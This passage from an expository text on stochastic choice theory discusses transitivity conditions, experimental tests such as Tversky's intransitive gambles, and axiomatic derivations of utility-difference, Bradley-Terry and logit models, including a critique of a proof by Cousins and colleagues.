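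For the converse, He and Natenzon construct a distance from the data. They use each option's place in the majority ranking as its utility. They make the distance between two options that do not tie nearly proportional to the gap between their places, with a small extra amount that grows as the choice probability approaches one half. Moderate transitivity keeps these extra amounts from violating the triangle inequality. If we drop the triangle inequality but keep everything else, the model fits exactly the weakly transitive probabilities. If we instead set every distance to 1, the model reduces to a utility-difference model.

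Moderate transitivity is much more restrictive than weak transitivity. If three options are labeled 1, 2 and 3 in majority order and no two choice probabilities are equal, then p(1,2), p(2,3) and p(1,3) can come in six orders of size. Weak transitivity allows all six, moderate transitivity excludes the two in which p(1,3) is smallest, and strong transitivity allows only the two in which p(1,3) is largest. He and Natenzon find that with five options, moderate transitivity allows fewer than one in 17 of the orders that weak transitivity allows. The fraction tends to zero as the number of options grows.

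### Evidence on the strong condition

He and Natenzon describe three experiments that violate strong transitivity but not moderate transitivity. In the oldest, Tversky and Russo showed pairs of rectangles to prison inmates in Michigan and asked which was larger. Two of the rectangles had equal areas but different shapes, and the inmates chose each of them half the time. A third was slightly larger than both. The inmates picked it 85% of the time against the rectangle with the more similar shape, but only 67% of the time against the other. Strong transitivity requires at least 85% in the second comparison too. Since this task has a correct answer, differences in taste can't explain the result.

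Soltani, De Martino and Camerer (2012) found the same pattern when 21 Caltech students chose between lotteries. The researchers adjusted a risky lottery and a safer one for each student until the student chose them about equally often. They then added a third lottery with a larger prize and a higher chance of winning than the safer one. Students chose it over the safer one 95% of the time, but over the risky one only 78% of the time. When Lea and Ryan (2015) played recorded mating calls to female túngara frogs, the frogs chose call B over call A in 63% of trials and A over C in 84%, but B over C in only 69%.

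Other researchers have found more support for the strong condition. Shah and colleagues quote a 1997 study by Ballinger and Wilcox, which rejected every parametric curve it tested but found that strong transitivity "usually survives scrutiny". The two sets of results may be compatible. When every pair of options is about equally hard to compare, the distances in the moderate utility model are nearly equal, and the model predicts that strong transitivity will hold. Researchers who find violations have often chosen options so that some pairs are more similar than others. But similarity also varies in ordinary sets of options. For example, two kidney patients who differ only in age are easier to compare than two who differ in everything. When the strong condition fails for this reason, no choice of utilities will make Bradley-Terry or a probit model with independent noise fit the choice probabilities.

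### Tversky's gambles

Violations of the weak condition are harder to find. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce some. He made five gambles, a to e, in which the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 in steps of 1/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents. Cards showed each prize as a number but each chance as a shaded part of a disc, so a difference of 1/24 was hard to see. Tversky expected some people to ignore that difference and choose the larger prize between adjacent gambles, but to choose the better chance when the gambles were far apart.

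He called this rule a *lexicographic semiorder*. It compares options on the most important feature and, if they differ by less than some threshold, on the next feature. A threshold alone produces ties that are not transitive, as with the patients whose years of life gained differ by a year and a half or less. Breaking those ties with a second feature can produce a full cycle.

Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took part in a preliminary session, and Tversky invited back the eight whose choices fitted the expected pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. The table gives the proportion of times participant 1 chose the row gamble over the column gamble.

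| | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| b | | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| c | | | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| d | | | | 0.85 |

This participant mostly chose a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e, but chose e over a 85% of the time. Six of the eight showed violations, all in the expected direction, and Tversky's statistical test rejected weak transitivity at the 5% level for five of them. Participant 4 explained afterwards that he chose the higher prize when two gambles were close and the better chance of winning when they were far apart. When asked, he said he did not think this could make his choices intransitive, but he was not sure.

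In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky again selected participants, keeping 15 of 36, and made sets of applicants to suit their thresholds. About 31% of the triples were cyclical, compared with the 20% he would have expected under weak transitivity.

He also proved a theorem that makes such cycles less surprising. Suppose a person compares two options one feature at a time, converts each difference into an advantage for one side, and adds up the advantages. With three or more features, this procedure is transitive only if every advantage is proportional to the size of the difference. If, say, a difference of 20 years of life counts for more than twice as much as a difference of 10, some of the possible options must form a cycle. Tallying is an extreme case, because it counts every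 difference the same, however large. The theorem doesn't show how often people would meet those options in practice, and Tversky thought such a rule could be a good approximation outside experiments designed to exploit it.

### Why noisy choices need a statistical model

Transitivity is a condition on preferences, but a table of frequencies does not show preferences directly, so a researcher needs an account of why the choices vary in order to test it. If the person has a fixed preference and makes random errors less than half the time, majority choices show that preference, and a violation of weak stochastic transitivity is evidence that it is intransitive. If the preference itself changes, as the professor's did from Monday to Friday, majority choices can form a cycle even when every preference is transitive. The appropriate test for up to five options is then the triangle condition.

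Regenwetter and colleagues favour the second account. They point out that people often choose each of two options close to half the time, and that it is implausible to call nearly half of someone's choices errors. *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007) also reports that Tversky's conclusion stayed controversial because his analysis did not allow participants to have different true preference orders.

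Sampling error is a separate problem because it can make transitive preferences look cyclic. Someone who is indifferent among three options and picks at random chooses each option in a pair with probability 0.5, which satisfies all three transitivity conditions and the triangle condition. If we observe this person an odd number of times on each pair, each majority is equally likely to go either way. Two of the eight possible combinations of majorities are cycles, so a cycle appears a quarter of the time, however many choices we collect. This problem is especially relevant to forced-choice experiments, because participants can't report indifference.

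Standard significance tests are poorly suited to this. A likelihood-ratio test measures how much better the model fits the data without the condition. If the observed frequencies satisfy the condition, the statistic is exactly zero, which happens often when the true probabilities lie on the edge of the permitted region. The usual chi-square distribution doesn't account for these zeros. The correct reference is a mixture of chi-square distributions, with weights that depend on the shape of the region near the best-fitting point. For Tversky's participant 5, who violated a single triangle condition, the mixture puts half its weight on zero. The statistic of 0.71 therefore has a p-value of 0.20, compared with 0.40 under an ordinary chi-square test with one degree of freedom.

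In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne applied the correct distribution to Tversky's data and found that only one of his violations of weak transitivity was significant. Their correction drew little attention. Regenwetter and colleagues counted over 600 citations of Tversky's paper in 20 years and fewer than 25 of the correction. However, a Bayesian reanalysis by Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson in 2005 again favoured Tversky's conclusions over the other models it considered.

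Counting cycles cannot replace a statistical test. Participant 1 violated six triangle conditions and participant 5 violated only one, but participant 1's data are more compatible with random utility (p = 0.34). Several small violations can be weaker evidence than one large violation, just as ten coins that each land slightly off an even split are weaker evidence of bias than one coin that always lands heads.

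### Retesting with random rankings

Regenwetter and colleagues tested all eight of Tversky's participants against random utility. Six had choice frequencies outside the region that random utility permits, but only one deviated significantly (p = 0.01), and another was borderline (p = 0.05). Tversky had picked these eight from 18 volunteers because they seemed likely to be intransitive. In the same test on 107 sets of group data from other studies, 12 fell outside the region, four of them significantly, which is about what chance would produce at the 5% level.

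They also repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student chose 20 times between each pair of gambles in three sets of five. One set updated Tversky's prizes to 2007 dollars, one gave every gamble the same expected value, and one offered non-cash prizes such as coffees and film rentals. One student violated random utility significantly in both cash sets, and nobody did in the third set. To check that the test could detect violations, they simulated data from 1,000 points chosen at random outside the region that random utility permits, and the test rejected random utility 76.6% of the time.

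It is less clear that these people had transitive preferences. Participant 4 described a rule that produces cycles, and his choices fitted it well, yet he passed the random utility test with a p-value of 0.25. Participant 1 nearly satisfied the triangle condition, with a largest sum around any cycle of 2.15 against a limit of 2. Evidently, a noisy lexicographic semiorder can produce choice frequencies that match, or nearly match, those from some distribution over rankings. The 76.6% figure averages over violations of every kind and size, and the test may be much worse at detecting this kind. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of intransitive preferences might fit the same data, but they consider their model the simpler explanation.

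Later studies mostly support transitivity for most people. Birnbaum and colleagues (2016), in *Risky decision making*, list three attempts to replicate Tversky's study, none of which found his pattern. Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober (2014), in *Transitive in our preferences, but transitive in different ways*, compared several models on data from seven earlier experiments and a new one with time pressure. Most participants were transitive, but different models of variability suited different people, and each person's type was largely stable across settings. An analyst who imposes the same stochastic condition on everyone will therefore probably misdescribe some people, even if everyone is transitive. Patients' preferences can also be variable without being intransitive. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* (2022) found this by applying the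 random-ranking test to people with damage to a part of the brain involved in valuing options.

There is evidence that a minority of people violate weak stochastic transitivity. In a commentary, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) reanalysed data from *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, a brain-imaging study in which Kalenscher and colleagues scored participants on an index of intransitivity. Two participants both scored 0.36. One's data strongly favoured unrestricted choice probabilities over both weak transitivity and random rankings, while the other's did not strongly favour any model.

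Carlos Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, in *Identifying non transitive preferences*, use response times so that they don't have to choose a model of noise. People answer easy choices faster and more accurately than hard ones, so the time a choice takes is evidence about the preference behind it. They apply this method to the same brain-imaging data and to a second data set, and find that a substantial percentage of the cycles reflect intransitive preferences rather than noise.

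## From a transitivity law to utility differences

Stochastic transitivity puts a lower bound on p(a,c). A more ambitious assumption is that p(a,b) and p(b,c) determine p(a,c) exactly, by a single rule, called a *transitivity law*, that applies to every three options. Cousins and colleagues combine this law with two other axioms and prove that choices must follow a utility-difference model, even though utility appears in none of the axioms.

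### Three axioms and a theorem

1. *Complementarity*: p(a,b) = 1 − p(b,a).
2. *Transitivity law*: for some continuous function f, p(a,c) = f(p(a,b), p(b,c)) for all options a, b and c.
3. *Codomain span*: for every option a and every probability r strictly between 0 and 1, there is an option b with p(a,b) = r.

Cousins and colleagues call the second axiom "weak transitivity", but it is unrelated to weak stochastic transitivity. It requires p(A,C) to depend only on p(A,B) and p(B,C), not on which patients A, B and C are. For example, if p(A,B) and p(D,E) are both 0.7, and p(B,C) and p(E,F) are both 0.8, then p(A,C) must equal p(D,F). The axiom does not specify what that shared value is.

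The theorem is that under these axioms there are a utility u and a link function σ with

p(a,b) = σ(u(a) − u(b)).

The link σ is continuous, strictly increasing from 0 to 1, and symmetric, meaning σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t). The Bradley-Terry and probit models are special cases.

### Proof

The proof treats f as a kind of addition, so we write r ⊕ s for f(r, s). It also assumes that no choice is certain, an assumption the axioms require but do not include.

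1. *Grouping does not matter.* For any r, s and t, codomain span supplies options with p(a,b) = r, p(b,c) = s and p(c,d) = t. Working out p(a,d) by way of c gives (r ⊕ s) ⊕ t, and working it out by way of b gives r ⊕ (s ⊕ t). The two must be equal.
2. *One half changes nothing.* Complementarity gives p(b,b) = 1/2. Applying the law to a, b and b gives r ⊕ 1/2 = r, and applying it to a, a and b gives 1/2 ⊕ r = r.
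3. *Every probability has an inverse.* Applying the law to a, b and a gives r ⊕ (1 − r) = p(a,a) = 1/2.
4. *Order is preserved.* If r > r′, then r ⊕ s > r′ ⊕ s for every s. The two sides can never be equal, because combining both with 1 − s would give r = r′. Since f is continuous, their difference cannot change sign as s varies without passing through zero. At s = 1/2 the difference is r − r′, which is positive, so it is positive everywhere. The same argument works with s on the left.
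5. *There is a scale on which ⊕ is ordinary addition.* Call the scale φ, and set φ(1/2) = 0 and φ(0.7) = 1. Then 0.7 ⊕ 0.7 gets the value 2, combining that with 0.7 gives 3, and so on. These probabilities rise towards 1. If they levelled off at some L below 1, continuity would give L ⊕ 0.7 = L, and 0.7 would have to equal 1/2. We can also divide the unit. As h rises from 1/2 to 0.7, h ⊕ h rises continuously from 1/2 to something above 0.7, so exactly one h has h ⊕ h = 0.7, and it gets the value 1/2. Repeated halving produces probabilities that shrink towards one half, and their multiples come as close as we like to any probability above one half. Continuity fills in the rest, and φ(1 − r) = −φ(r) extends the scale below one half.
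6. *The scale gives a utility.* Pick any reference option x₀ and let u(x) = φ(p(x,x₀)). Then φ(p(a,b)) = φ(p(a,x₀)) + φ(p(x₀,b)) = u(a) − u(b). With σ as the inverse of φ, this is p(a,b) = σ(u(a) − u(b)).

Steps 1 to 3 show that the probabilities between 0 and 1 form a *group* under ⊕, where 1/2 acts as zero and 1 − r acts as −r. Step 5 is a special case of a theorem, usually credited to János Aczél, that any continuous group operation on an open interval is addition on a changed scale.

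In the running example, φ(0.7) and φ(0.8) are both positive, so their sum is larger than either and p(A,C) must be above 0.8. The axioms allow any value between 0.8 and 1, depending on the law. The logistic curve gives 0.903 and the normal curve gives 0.914. The Cauchy distribution, a bell curve with much heavier tails, gives 0.859.

Cousins and colleagues point out that once the law is known, n − 1 pairwise probabilities are enough for n options, as long as they link all the options together. For a hundred patients, that means 99 probabilities instead of 4,950.

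### What the choices determine

Under the three axioms, a complete set of choice probabilities determines f, because codomain span guarantees that there are options for every pair of probabilities. The choice probabilities also determine φ up to a positive multiple. If a second scale also turned ⊕ into addition, the map from one scale to the other would be continuous and preserve sums, so it could only be multiplication by a constant.

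Utility is therefore unique up to its unit and its zero point. We can multiply u by a positive number if we stretch σ to match, and we can add a constant to u by changing the reference option. Ratios of utility differences stay fixed, so we can meaningfully say that the gap between A and B is half the gap between B and C. If choices never varied, we could not make this comparison. Even without knowing σ, we can find an option whose utility is halfway between those of A and C by looking for an M with p(A,M) = p(M,C).

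With few options, most of this is lost. Suppose we have only the three patients and p(A,C) = 0.85. Let the utility gap between A and B be any positive number x, and the gap between B and C any larger number y. An increasing curve can pass through 0.7 at x, 0.8 at y and 0.85 at x + y, so y could be 1% larger than x or a thousand times larger. An analyst who reports a particular ratio of these gaps got it from the assumed curve, not from the choices.

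### The published proof

Cousins and colleagues prove the theorem differently. They first show that r ⊕ s = s ⊕ r, using a long chain of options in which each beats the next with the same probability, just above one half. The links in one stretch of the chain combine to give roughly r, and those in the next stretch give roughly s. Because the links are all alike, the two stretches can swap places. They then use a theorem by Zaheer and colleagues (2017), from work on neural networks that take sets as input, to write r ⊕ s = ρ(φ(r) + φ(s)) for continuous functions ρ and φ. Finally, they use complementarity to show that ρ is the inverse of φ.

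The second step has a gap, because symmetry and continuity do not guarantee that φ(r) can be a single number. The function max(r, s) is symmetric and continuous. Suppose it could be written as ρ(φ(r) + φ(s)). Setting r = s shows that φ never repeats a value, so it always rises or always falls. If r is fixed and s varies below it, the maximum stays at r while φ(r) + φ(s) moves through an interval, so ρ must equal r throughout that interval. For a slightly larger r′, ρ must equal r′ throughout a second interval that overlaps the first, so ρ would have to take two different values at the same point.

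The maximum even satisfies the grouping rule in step 1, but it lacks inverses, since r can't be recovered from s and max(r, s) when s is larger. The group proof uses inverses in step 4 and also proves symmetry, so the theorem still holds. It also fills a smaller gap, because Cousins and colleagues assert without argument that the probability of choosing the first option over later options in the chain keeps rising and approaches 1.

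### Certain choices

A more basic problem is in the statement of the second axiom. As printed, f is continuous for all probabilities from 0 to 1 inclusive, but no law that fits the other axioms can be. The logistic law shows why:

f(r, s) = rs / (rs + (1 − r)(1 − s))

Let r approach 1 and s approach 0. If s = 1 − r, f is always 1/2. If r = 1 − t and s = t², then f = t/(1 + 2t), which approaches 0 as t shrinks. If r = 1 − t² and s = t, then f = (1 + t)/(1 + 2t), which approaches 1. No value for f(1, 0) is consistent with all three paths.

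Other laws fail too. If f were continuous up to the edges, steps 1 to 3 would also hold for the probabilities 0 and 1. Combining with 1 would then be a continuous map from the interval [0, 1] onto itself, and combining with 0 would undo it. Such a map always sends endpoints to endpoints, but this one would send 1/2 to 1. The three axioms, taken literally, therefore contradict one another.

Cousins and colleagues come close to this point when they remark in their proof that a transitivity law is incompatible with certainty. If a person would always choose both a and b over some option z, then p(a,b) = f(1, 0). The same holds for any two options that always beat z, so all such pairs would need the same choice probability. Requiring that no choice is certain and defining f only for probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 fixes this. The preprint and the version published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning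 conference, have the same axioms and proof, so neither includes this fix or closes the gap in the second step.

The repair has a small drawback. A patient who would gain 20 more years of life than another, and is no worse in any other way, must still lose occasionally. No experiment could distinguish a probability of 1 from one of 0.99999, so this drawback is mostly theoretical. Some utility-difference models do allow certainty. *Stochastic Expected Utility for Binary Choice* (Ryan, 2019) also studies models in which σ can be flat in places. An example is the rule that p(a,b) is 1/2 plus the utility difference, cut off at 0 and 1. If the possible differences extend past the cut-off, this rule has no transitivity law, because a probability of 1 no longer shows how large the difference is.

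### Finite sets of options

Most of the theorem's strength comes from codomain span, which requires utility to take every real value. No finite set of options satisfies it, and neither does any set with a best or worst option. In the first kidney data set that Cousins and colleagues use, patients have four features with three possible values each. There are therefore 81 possible patients, and each can be compared with only 80 others.

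Without codomain span, the other two axioms permit cycles. The inattentive tallier has p(A,B) = 0.7 and p(B,C) = 0.8, and could have p(C,A) = 0.6, which would complete a cycle. A transitivity law for these choices has to satisfy f(0.7, 0.8) = 0.4, f(0.8, 0.6) = 0.3 and f(0.6, 0.7) = 0.2, along with three similar equations for the opposite direction and some for repeated options. There are finitely many equations, and no two give f different values at the same point, so some continuous function satisfies them all and the tallier has a transitivity law.

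On a finite set, a transitivity law has consequences only when the same two probabilities occur together more than once. Codomain span ensures that such repeats occur throughout the set. For a real survey, the axiom is best understood as a claim about choices the person could face. We imagine adding patients until every probability occurs, and we assume that the law would still hold. The tallier's choices could not be extended this way, because the theorem would apply to the enlarged set and rule out the cycle.

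### Are the axioms weaker than the classical ones?

Together, the three axioms imply both a single utility function and strong stochastic transitivity, which Cousins and colleagues list in their introduction among the classical assumptions that decades of experiments have contradicted. Yet they describe their axioms as "strictly weaker" than those common in classical choice theory. They explain that a transitivity law does not assume that preferences are transitive overall or that they come from a single utility function. The tallier shows that this is true of the law alone.

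The evidence against strong transitivity therefore counts against these axioms too. Under a transitivity law, replacing an option with one it ties with changes nothing (step 2), so the largest rectangle in Tversky and Russo's experiment should have beaten the two tied rectangles equally often, but it beat the more similar one far more often. This prediction doesn't depend on codomain span. He and Natenzon criticize earlier derivations by Debreu, Luce and others for the same reason, since they all impose strong transitivity and ignore how similar the options are.

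The axioms are weaker than the classical ones in an important respect because they leave σ open, whereas Luce's choice axiom fixes it as the logistic curve. They also leave open how a patient's features combine into a utility, so a person who cares only whether a patient has any dependents can satisfy them. But a person who decides by tallying cannot satisfy them, at least when the tallies produce a cycle. This is awkward because tallying is one of the rules of thumb that motivated the work, and one of the simulated decision-makers in the paper's experiments uses it.

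The first part of the same theorem is the formula p(a,b) = h(s(a) − s(b)), which needs only complementarity. It restricts nothing, despite its resemblance to the main result, because the scores can be powers of two, which give every pair its own difference. If A, B and C have scores 1, 2 and 4 and a fourth patient has score 8, the new differences are −7, −6 and −4. None of these has come up before, so the earlier choices imply nothing about the new patient. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that this representation is not unique and may be intransitive. It becomes informative only when h has to be increasing, which requires the other two axioms.

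### The quadruple condition

The economist Gerard Debreu derived utility differences from a different axiom in 1958. His *quadruple condition* applies to any four options:

p(a,b) ≥ p(a′,b′) if and only if p(a,a′) ≥ p(b,b′).

Every utility-difference model with a strictly increasing σ satisfies the quadruple condition, because u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(a′) − u(b′) rearranges to u(a) − u(a′) ≥ u(b) − u(b′). Debreu proved a converse for sets of options that satisfy *solvability*, which means that whenever p(a,b) ≥ r ≥ p(a,c) for a number r between 0 and 1, some option d has p(a,d) = r. Solvability is weaker than codomain span because it rules out gaps between probabilities but allows a best and a worst option. Ryan notes that Doignon and Falmagne (1974) later weakened the quadruple condition to something closer to strong transitivity, and that Köbberling (2006) relaxed solvability.

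The quadruple condition implies a transitivity law, though not necessarily a continuous one. Suppose p(a,b) = p(a′,b′) and p(b,c) = p(b′,c′). Applying the condition to each equality gives p(a,a′) = p(b,b′) and p(b,b′) = p(c,c′). So p(a,a′) = p(c,c′), and applying the condition again gives p(a,c) = p(a′,c′). p(a,b) and p(b,c) therefore determine p(a,c).

Conversely, a transitivity law implies the quadruple condition for equal probabilities if ⊕ is symmetric, meaning that the order of combination does not matter. Let r be the common value of p(a,b) and p(a′,b′), and let s = p(b,a′). Then p(a,a′) = r ⊕ s and p(b,b′) = s ⊕ r, which are equal by symmetry. So Cousins and colleagues in effect prove part of Debreu's condition when they prove that ⊕ is symmetric.

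The quadruple condition has the advantage of restricting small sets of options directly. In the running example, it implies that p(B,C) ≥ p(A,C) if and only if p(B,A) ≥ p(C,C) = 1/2. Since p(B,A) is 0.3, p(A,C) must be above 0.8. This is the same bound as before, but we didn't need to imagine any more patients to get it.

With three options, the condition adds nothing to the strict form of strong transitivity, but with four it can. Ryan constructs an example in which each option has a score between 0 and 1, and an option with score x beats one with a lower score y with probability 1/2 + x²(x − y)/2. A given gap in scores therefore matters more when the better option is very good. Four options with scores 1, 7/8, 1/2 and 0 have these probabilities:

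| Probability of choosing | against b | against c | against d |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (score 1) | 0.563 | 0.750 | 1.000 |
| b (score 7/8) | | 0.644 | 0.835 |
| c (score 1/2) | | | 0.563 |

Strong transitivity holds for any three of these options, but the quadruple condition fails. Since p(a,b) = p(c,d), it requires p(a,c) = p(b,d), but p(a,c) is 0.750 and p(b,d) is 0.835. In terms of ⊕, 0.563 ⊕ 0.644 = 0.750 and 0.644 ⊕ 0.563 = 0.835. No u and σ can reproduce this, because two utility differences have the same sum in either order.

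On a finite set, even the quadruple condition does not guarantee a utility-difference model. Ryan calls this case "especially problematic" and cites Scott (1964). The guarantee fails because each comparison of two choice probabilities becomes a linear inequality between utilities, and a long list of inequalities can be inconsistent even when every short list drawn from it is consistent. An analyst can check a particular table of probabilities by linear programming, as with random utility, but a general list of conditions has to grow with the number of options.

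### Lotteries as a measure of utility

When the options are lotteries, mixing them provides another way to measure utility differences. Write aλb for the lottery that gives a with probability λ and b otherwise. Ryan assumes complementarity, the strict form of strong transitivity, a continuity condition and two axioms about mixtures:

- *Weak independence*: if the person usually chooses a 50-50 mixture of a and c over a 50-50 mixture of b and c, then they usually choose a over a 50-50 mixture of a and b, and usually choose that mixture over b.
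- *Stochastic symmetry*: p(a, aλb) = p(bλa, b).

Weak independence, together with the other conditions, makes utility linear in probabilities, as in expected utility theory. For example, the utility of a 50-50 mixture of a and b is halfway between theirs. The utility difference between a and aλb is therefore 1 − λ times the difference between a and b, and so is the difference between bλa and b. Stochastic symmetry requires that a be chosen over aλb with the same probability as bλa over b. Ryan proves that this is enough to make every choice probability depend only on the utility difference between the two options.

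Without a further assumption, σ can jump. In one of Ryan's examples, the person chooses the better of any two options more than 75% of the time, however small the difference, so probabilities between 50% and 75% never occur. Adding solvability makes σ continuous.

Separating the two axioms helps to interpret failed tests. Loomes and Sugden (1998) tested whether p(aλc, bλc) stays the same when another lottery replaces c on both sides, a condition that follows from expected utility and utility-difference noise together. Their data firmly rejected this joint condition, but the rejection alone could not show which of the two assumptions was wrong. Ryan proposes testing stochastic symmetry as well. If it holds while the joint condition fails, the problem is expected utility.

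Both conditions can also be tested on pooled data. Each equates two choice probabilities, so if it holds for every person, it holds for the group average. This does not follow for a transitivity law. In the earlier example, everyone in the group fitted Bradley-Terry, but the group averages did not.

Some evidence suggests that the noise is also at fault. In *Empirical tests of stochastic binary choice models*, Pan had participants make the same pairwise choices repeatedly. The results contradicted the utility-difference form but supported models in which choice probabilities depend on the two options' expected utilities in a more general way. We would expect this if people behaved as in the four-option example, where each option has a single utility but there is no fixed relationship between a utility gap and a choice probability.

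## The choice axiom and the Bradley-Terry model

The three axioms behind the utility-difference model do not determine σ, so in the running example p(A,C) can be anything between 0.8 and 1. In 1959 Luce proposed a single condition that allows only one value for p(A,C). Under this condition, the odds between two options are the same on every menu that contains both, whatever the menu's size.

### Constant ratios

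Luce's *choice axiom* is that for any menu M containing a and b,

p(a | M) / p(b | M) = p(a,b) / p(b,a).

We assume no probability is zero, so the ratios exist. If a person chooses A over B with odds of 7 to 3, then A must also be 7/3 times as likely as B to be chosen from {A,B,C}, or from any menu of a hundred patients that includes them both. Economists usually call this condition *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. It is a probabilistic condition similar to WARP, under which a new option can displace an old pick only by becoming a pick itself. Under the choice axiom, a new option can take probability from the others only in proportion to what they already had.

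The formula follows in two lines. Let v(a), the *strength* of a, be the probability of choosing a from the full set of options. In any smaller menu the probabilities must have the same ratios as the strengths, and they must sum to 1, so

p(a | M) = v(a) / Σ v(b),

where the sum runs over the options b in M. This is the *multinomial logit* model. Conversely, any strengths used in this way satisfy the axiom, because the sum cancels when we divide one probability by another. With u(a) = ln v(a), the formula for a pair becomes 1 / (1 + e^−(u(a) − u(b))), which is Bradley-Terry.

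Odds therefore multiply along a chain. In the running example, the odds of A over B are 7/3 and the odds of B over C are 4, so the odds of A over C are 28/3 and p(A,C) = 28/31, or 0.903. Strengths of 28, 12 and 3 fit all three pairs and predict probabilities of 0.651, 0.279 and 0.070 for choosing A, B and C from the three-way menu. None of the earlier axioms is strong enough to derive these three probabilities from two pairwise ones.

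Multinomial logit is a special case of random utility, since independent Gumbel noise produces it, but the choice axiom is much more restrictive than random utility. The shares of 65%, 25% and 10% that illustrated the Block-Marschak polynomials came from a distribution over rankings, so they are consistent with random utility. They violate the choice axiom because the odds of B over C were 4 when only those two were offered and 2.5 in the larger menu.

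### The product rule for pairs

With only pairwise data, an analyst cannot check the choice axiom directly but can check the *product rule*:

p(a,b) p(b,c) p(c,a) = p(b,a) p(c,b) p(a,c).

If someone makes the three choices independently, the left side is the probability of a cycle in one direction and the right side is the probability of the reverse cycle, so the rule requires the two cycles to be equally likely. The rule holds when p(A,C) = 0.903, since both sides are about 0.054, but fails when p(A,C) = 0.85, since the sides are then 0.084 and 0.051.

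For pairs, the product rule implies the Bradley-Terry model, as the choice axiom does. Dividing one side of the rule by the other shows that the odds of a over c equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c. If v(a) is the odds of a over any fixed reference option x₀, then the odds of a over b are v(a)/v(b), which is the Bradley-Terry model. For a hundred patients, the product rule amounts to 4,851 independent equations (the 4,950 pairs less the 99 that determine the rest).

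Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) point out in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* that most data sets contain neither every menu nor every pair. They characterise the model for any collection of menus and allow zero probabilities. The two classical conditions are not enough for this general case. Suppose we have data only on the pairs {a,b}, {b,c}, {c,d} and {d,a}. No three options have data on all three of their pairs, so we cannot test the product rule. Yet under Bradley-Terry, the odds of a over b, b over c, c over d and d over a must still multiply to 1.

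Cousins and colleagues use the choice axiom to extend their model from pairs to larger menus. They prove that if choices among three or more options obey the axiom, the pairwise probabilities fit a utility-difference model with a logistic σ. The proof multiplies odds, as above. In the notation of the transitivity law, ⊕ multiplies odds, so the scale φ that turns ⊕ into addition is the log-odds, whose inverse is the logistic curve. With only a few options, other curves may fit too.

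The theorem also implies that other pairwise models cannot be extended to larger menus in this way. A probit chooser with the same first two probabilities has p(A,C) = 0.914, or odds of 10.6. No probabilities for {A,B,C} can reproduce all three pairwise ratios, because 7/3 times 4 is about 9.33, not 10.6. Cousins and colleagues give rock, paper, scissors as a more extreme case. They concede that their theorem is interesting only insofar as the Bradley-Terry model is believable.

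### Independence across unrelated decisions

*A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit* (Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula from a quite different argument, one that doesn't involve adding an option to a menu. The paper considers people who face several unrelated decisions, such as a driver who chooses one trip in the morning and another in the afternoon. Each action has an outcome made of quantities that add up across decisions, like revenue, time and fuel.

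For kidneys, the quantity could be years of life gained. Suppose a doctor has two separate cases, and in each must choose between a patient who would gain 10 years and one who would gain 11. We can treat the two cases as one joint decision with four possible actions, whose totals are 20, 21, 21 and 22 years. There are three axioms:

- *Decomposability*: the probability of a joint choice is the product of the probabilities of its parts, each faced alone.
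- *Monotonicity*: if one action's outcome is at least as good as another's in every respect, the person is at least as likely to choose it.
- *Continuity*: small changes in outcomes make only small changes in probabilities.

If the doctor picks the 11-year patient two thirds of the time in a single case, decomposability implies that the four joint actions for two such cases have probabilities 1/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 4/9. Sandomirskiy and colleagues prove that the three axioms together imply multinomial logit, with utility linear in the outcomes.

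The idea of the proof is to offset a large difference against many small ones. Take a new case in which one patient would gain three years more than the other, and combine it with three of the one-year cases. The doctor could choose the better patient in the new case and the worse one in each of the others. Or the doctor could do the reverse. Both give the same total, so by monotonicity they are equally likely. Let p be the probability of choosing the better patient in the new case. By decomposability,

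p × (1/3)³ = (1 − p) × (2/3)³,

so the odds are 2³ = 8. Each extra year doubles the odds. The same calculation handles fractions of a year (two half-year differences offset one full year), and continuity covers everything else. It also applies to any two options in a larger menu, whatever else that menu contains, so constant ratios come out as a consequence.

Together, these axioms are surprisingly strong. In one of the paper's examples, three actions pay 0, 2 and 7, and a person chooses the worst one 5% of the time. Monotonicity alone implies only that they choose the best one at least 47.5% of the time. Adding decomposability fixes that probability at 83.8%.

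Utility is linear because outcomes are assumed to add. Sandomirskiy and colleagues also prove a version that allows other ways of combining outcomes, in which utility need only add across unrelated decisions. For example, for independent gambles with normally distributed payoffs, utility is a weighted sum of mean and variance.

The simple version rests on strong assumptions about how doctors allocate kidneys. It doesn't fit a doctor who thinks the second year of life matters more than the twenty-first, or one who favours a younger patient in the first case and then tries to compensate in the second.

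### Mixtures of logits

Decomposability is least plausible for pooled data. If some people are careful and others careless, someone who picks the 11-year patient in the first case is more likely to do so in the second. Sandomirskiy and colleagues therefore weaken it to *independence of irrelevant decisions*, which requires only that each part of a joint decision have the same overall probabilities as it has alone. The four joint actions could then have probabilities 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2, because the 11-year patient is still chosen two thirds of the time in each case. They could not have probabilities 1/8, 2/8, 2/8 and 3/8, because the 11-year patient would then be chosen only 5/8 of the time in each case.

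With monotonicity and continuity, the weaker axiom implies that choice probabilities follow a mixture of linear logits, which economists call *random coefficients logit*. The model draws a set of weights on the outcomes from a fixed distribution, and the person then chooses by multinomial logit with those weights.

To see why, we can imagine repeating the same decision forever. Swapping two repetitions doesn't change the total outcome, so by monotonicity it doesn't change the probability. Bruno de Finetti's theorem implies that any infinite sequence with this property is a mixture of sequences in which the choices are independent. The earlier proof applies to each of those sequences.

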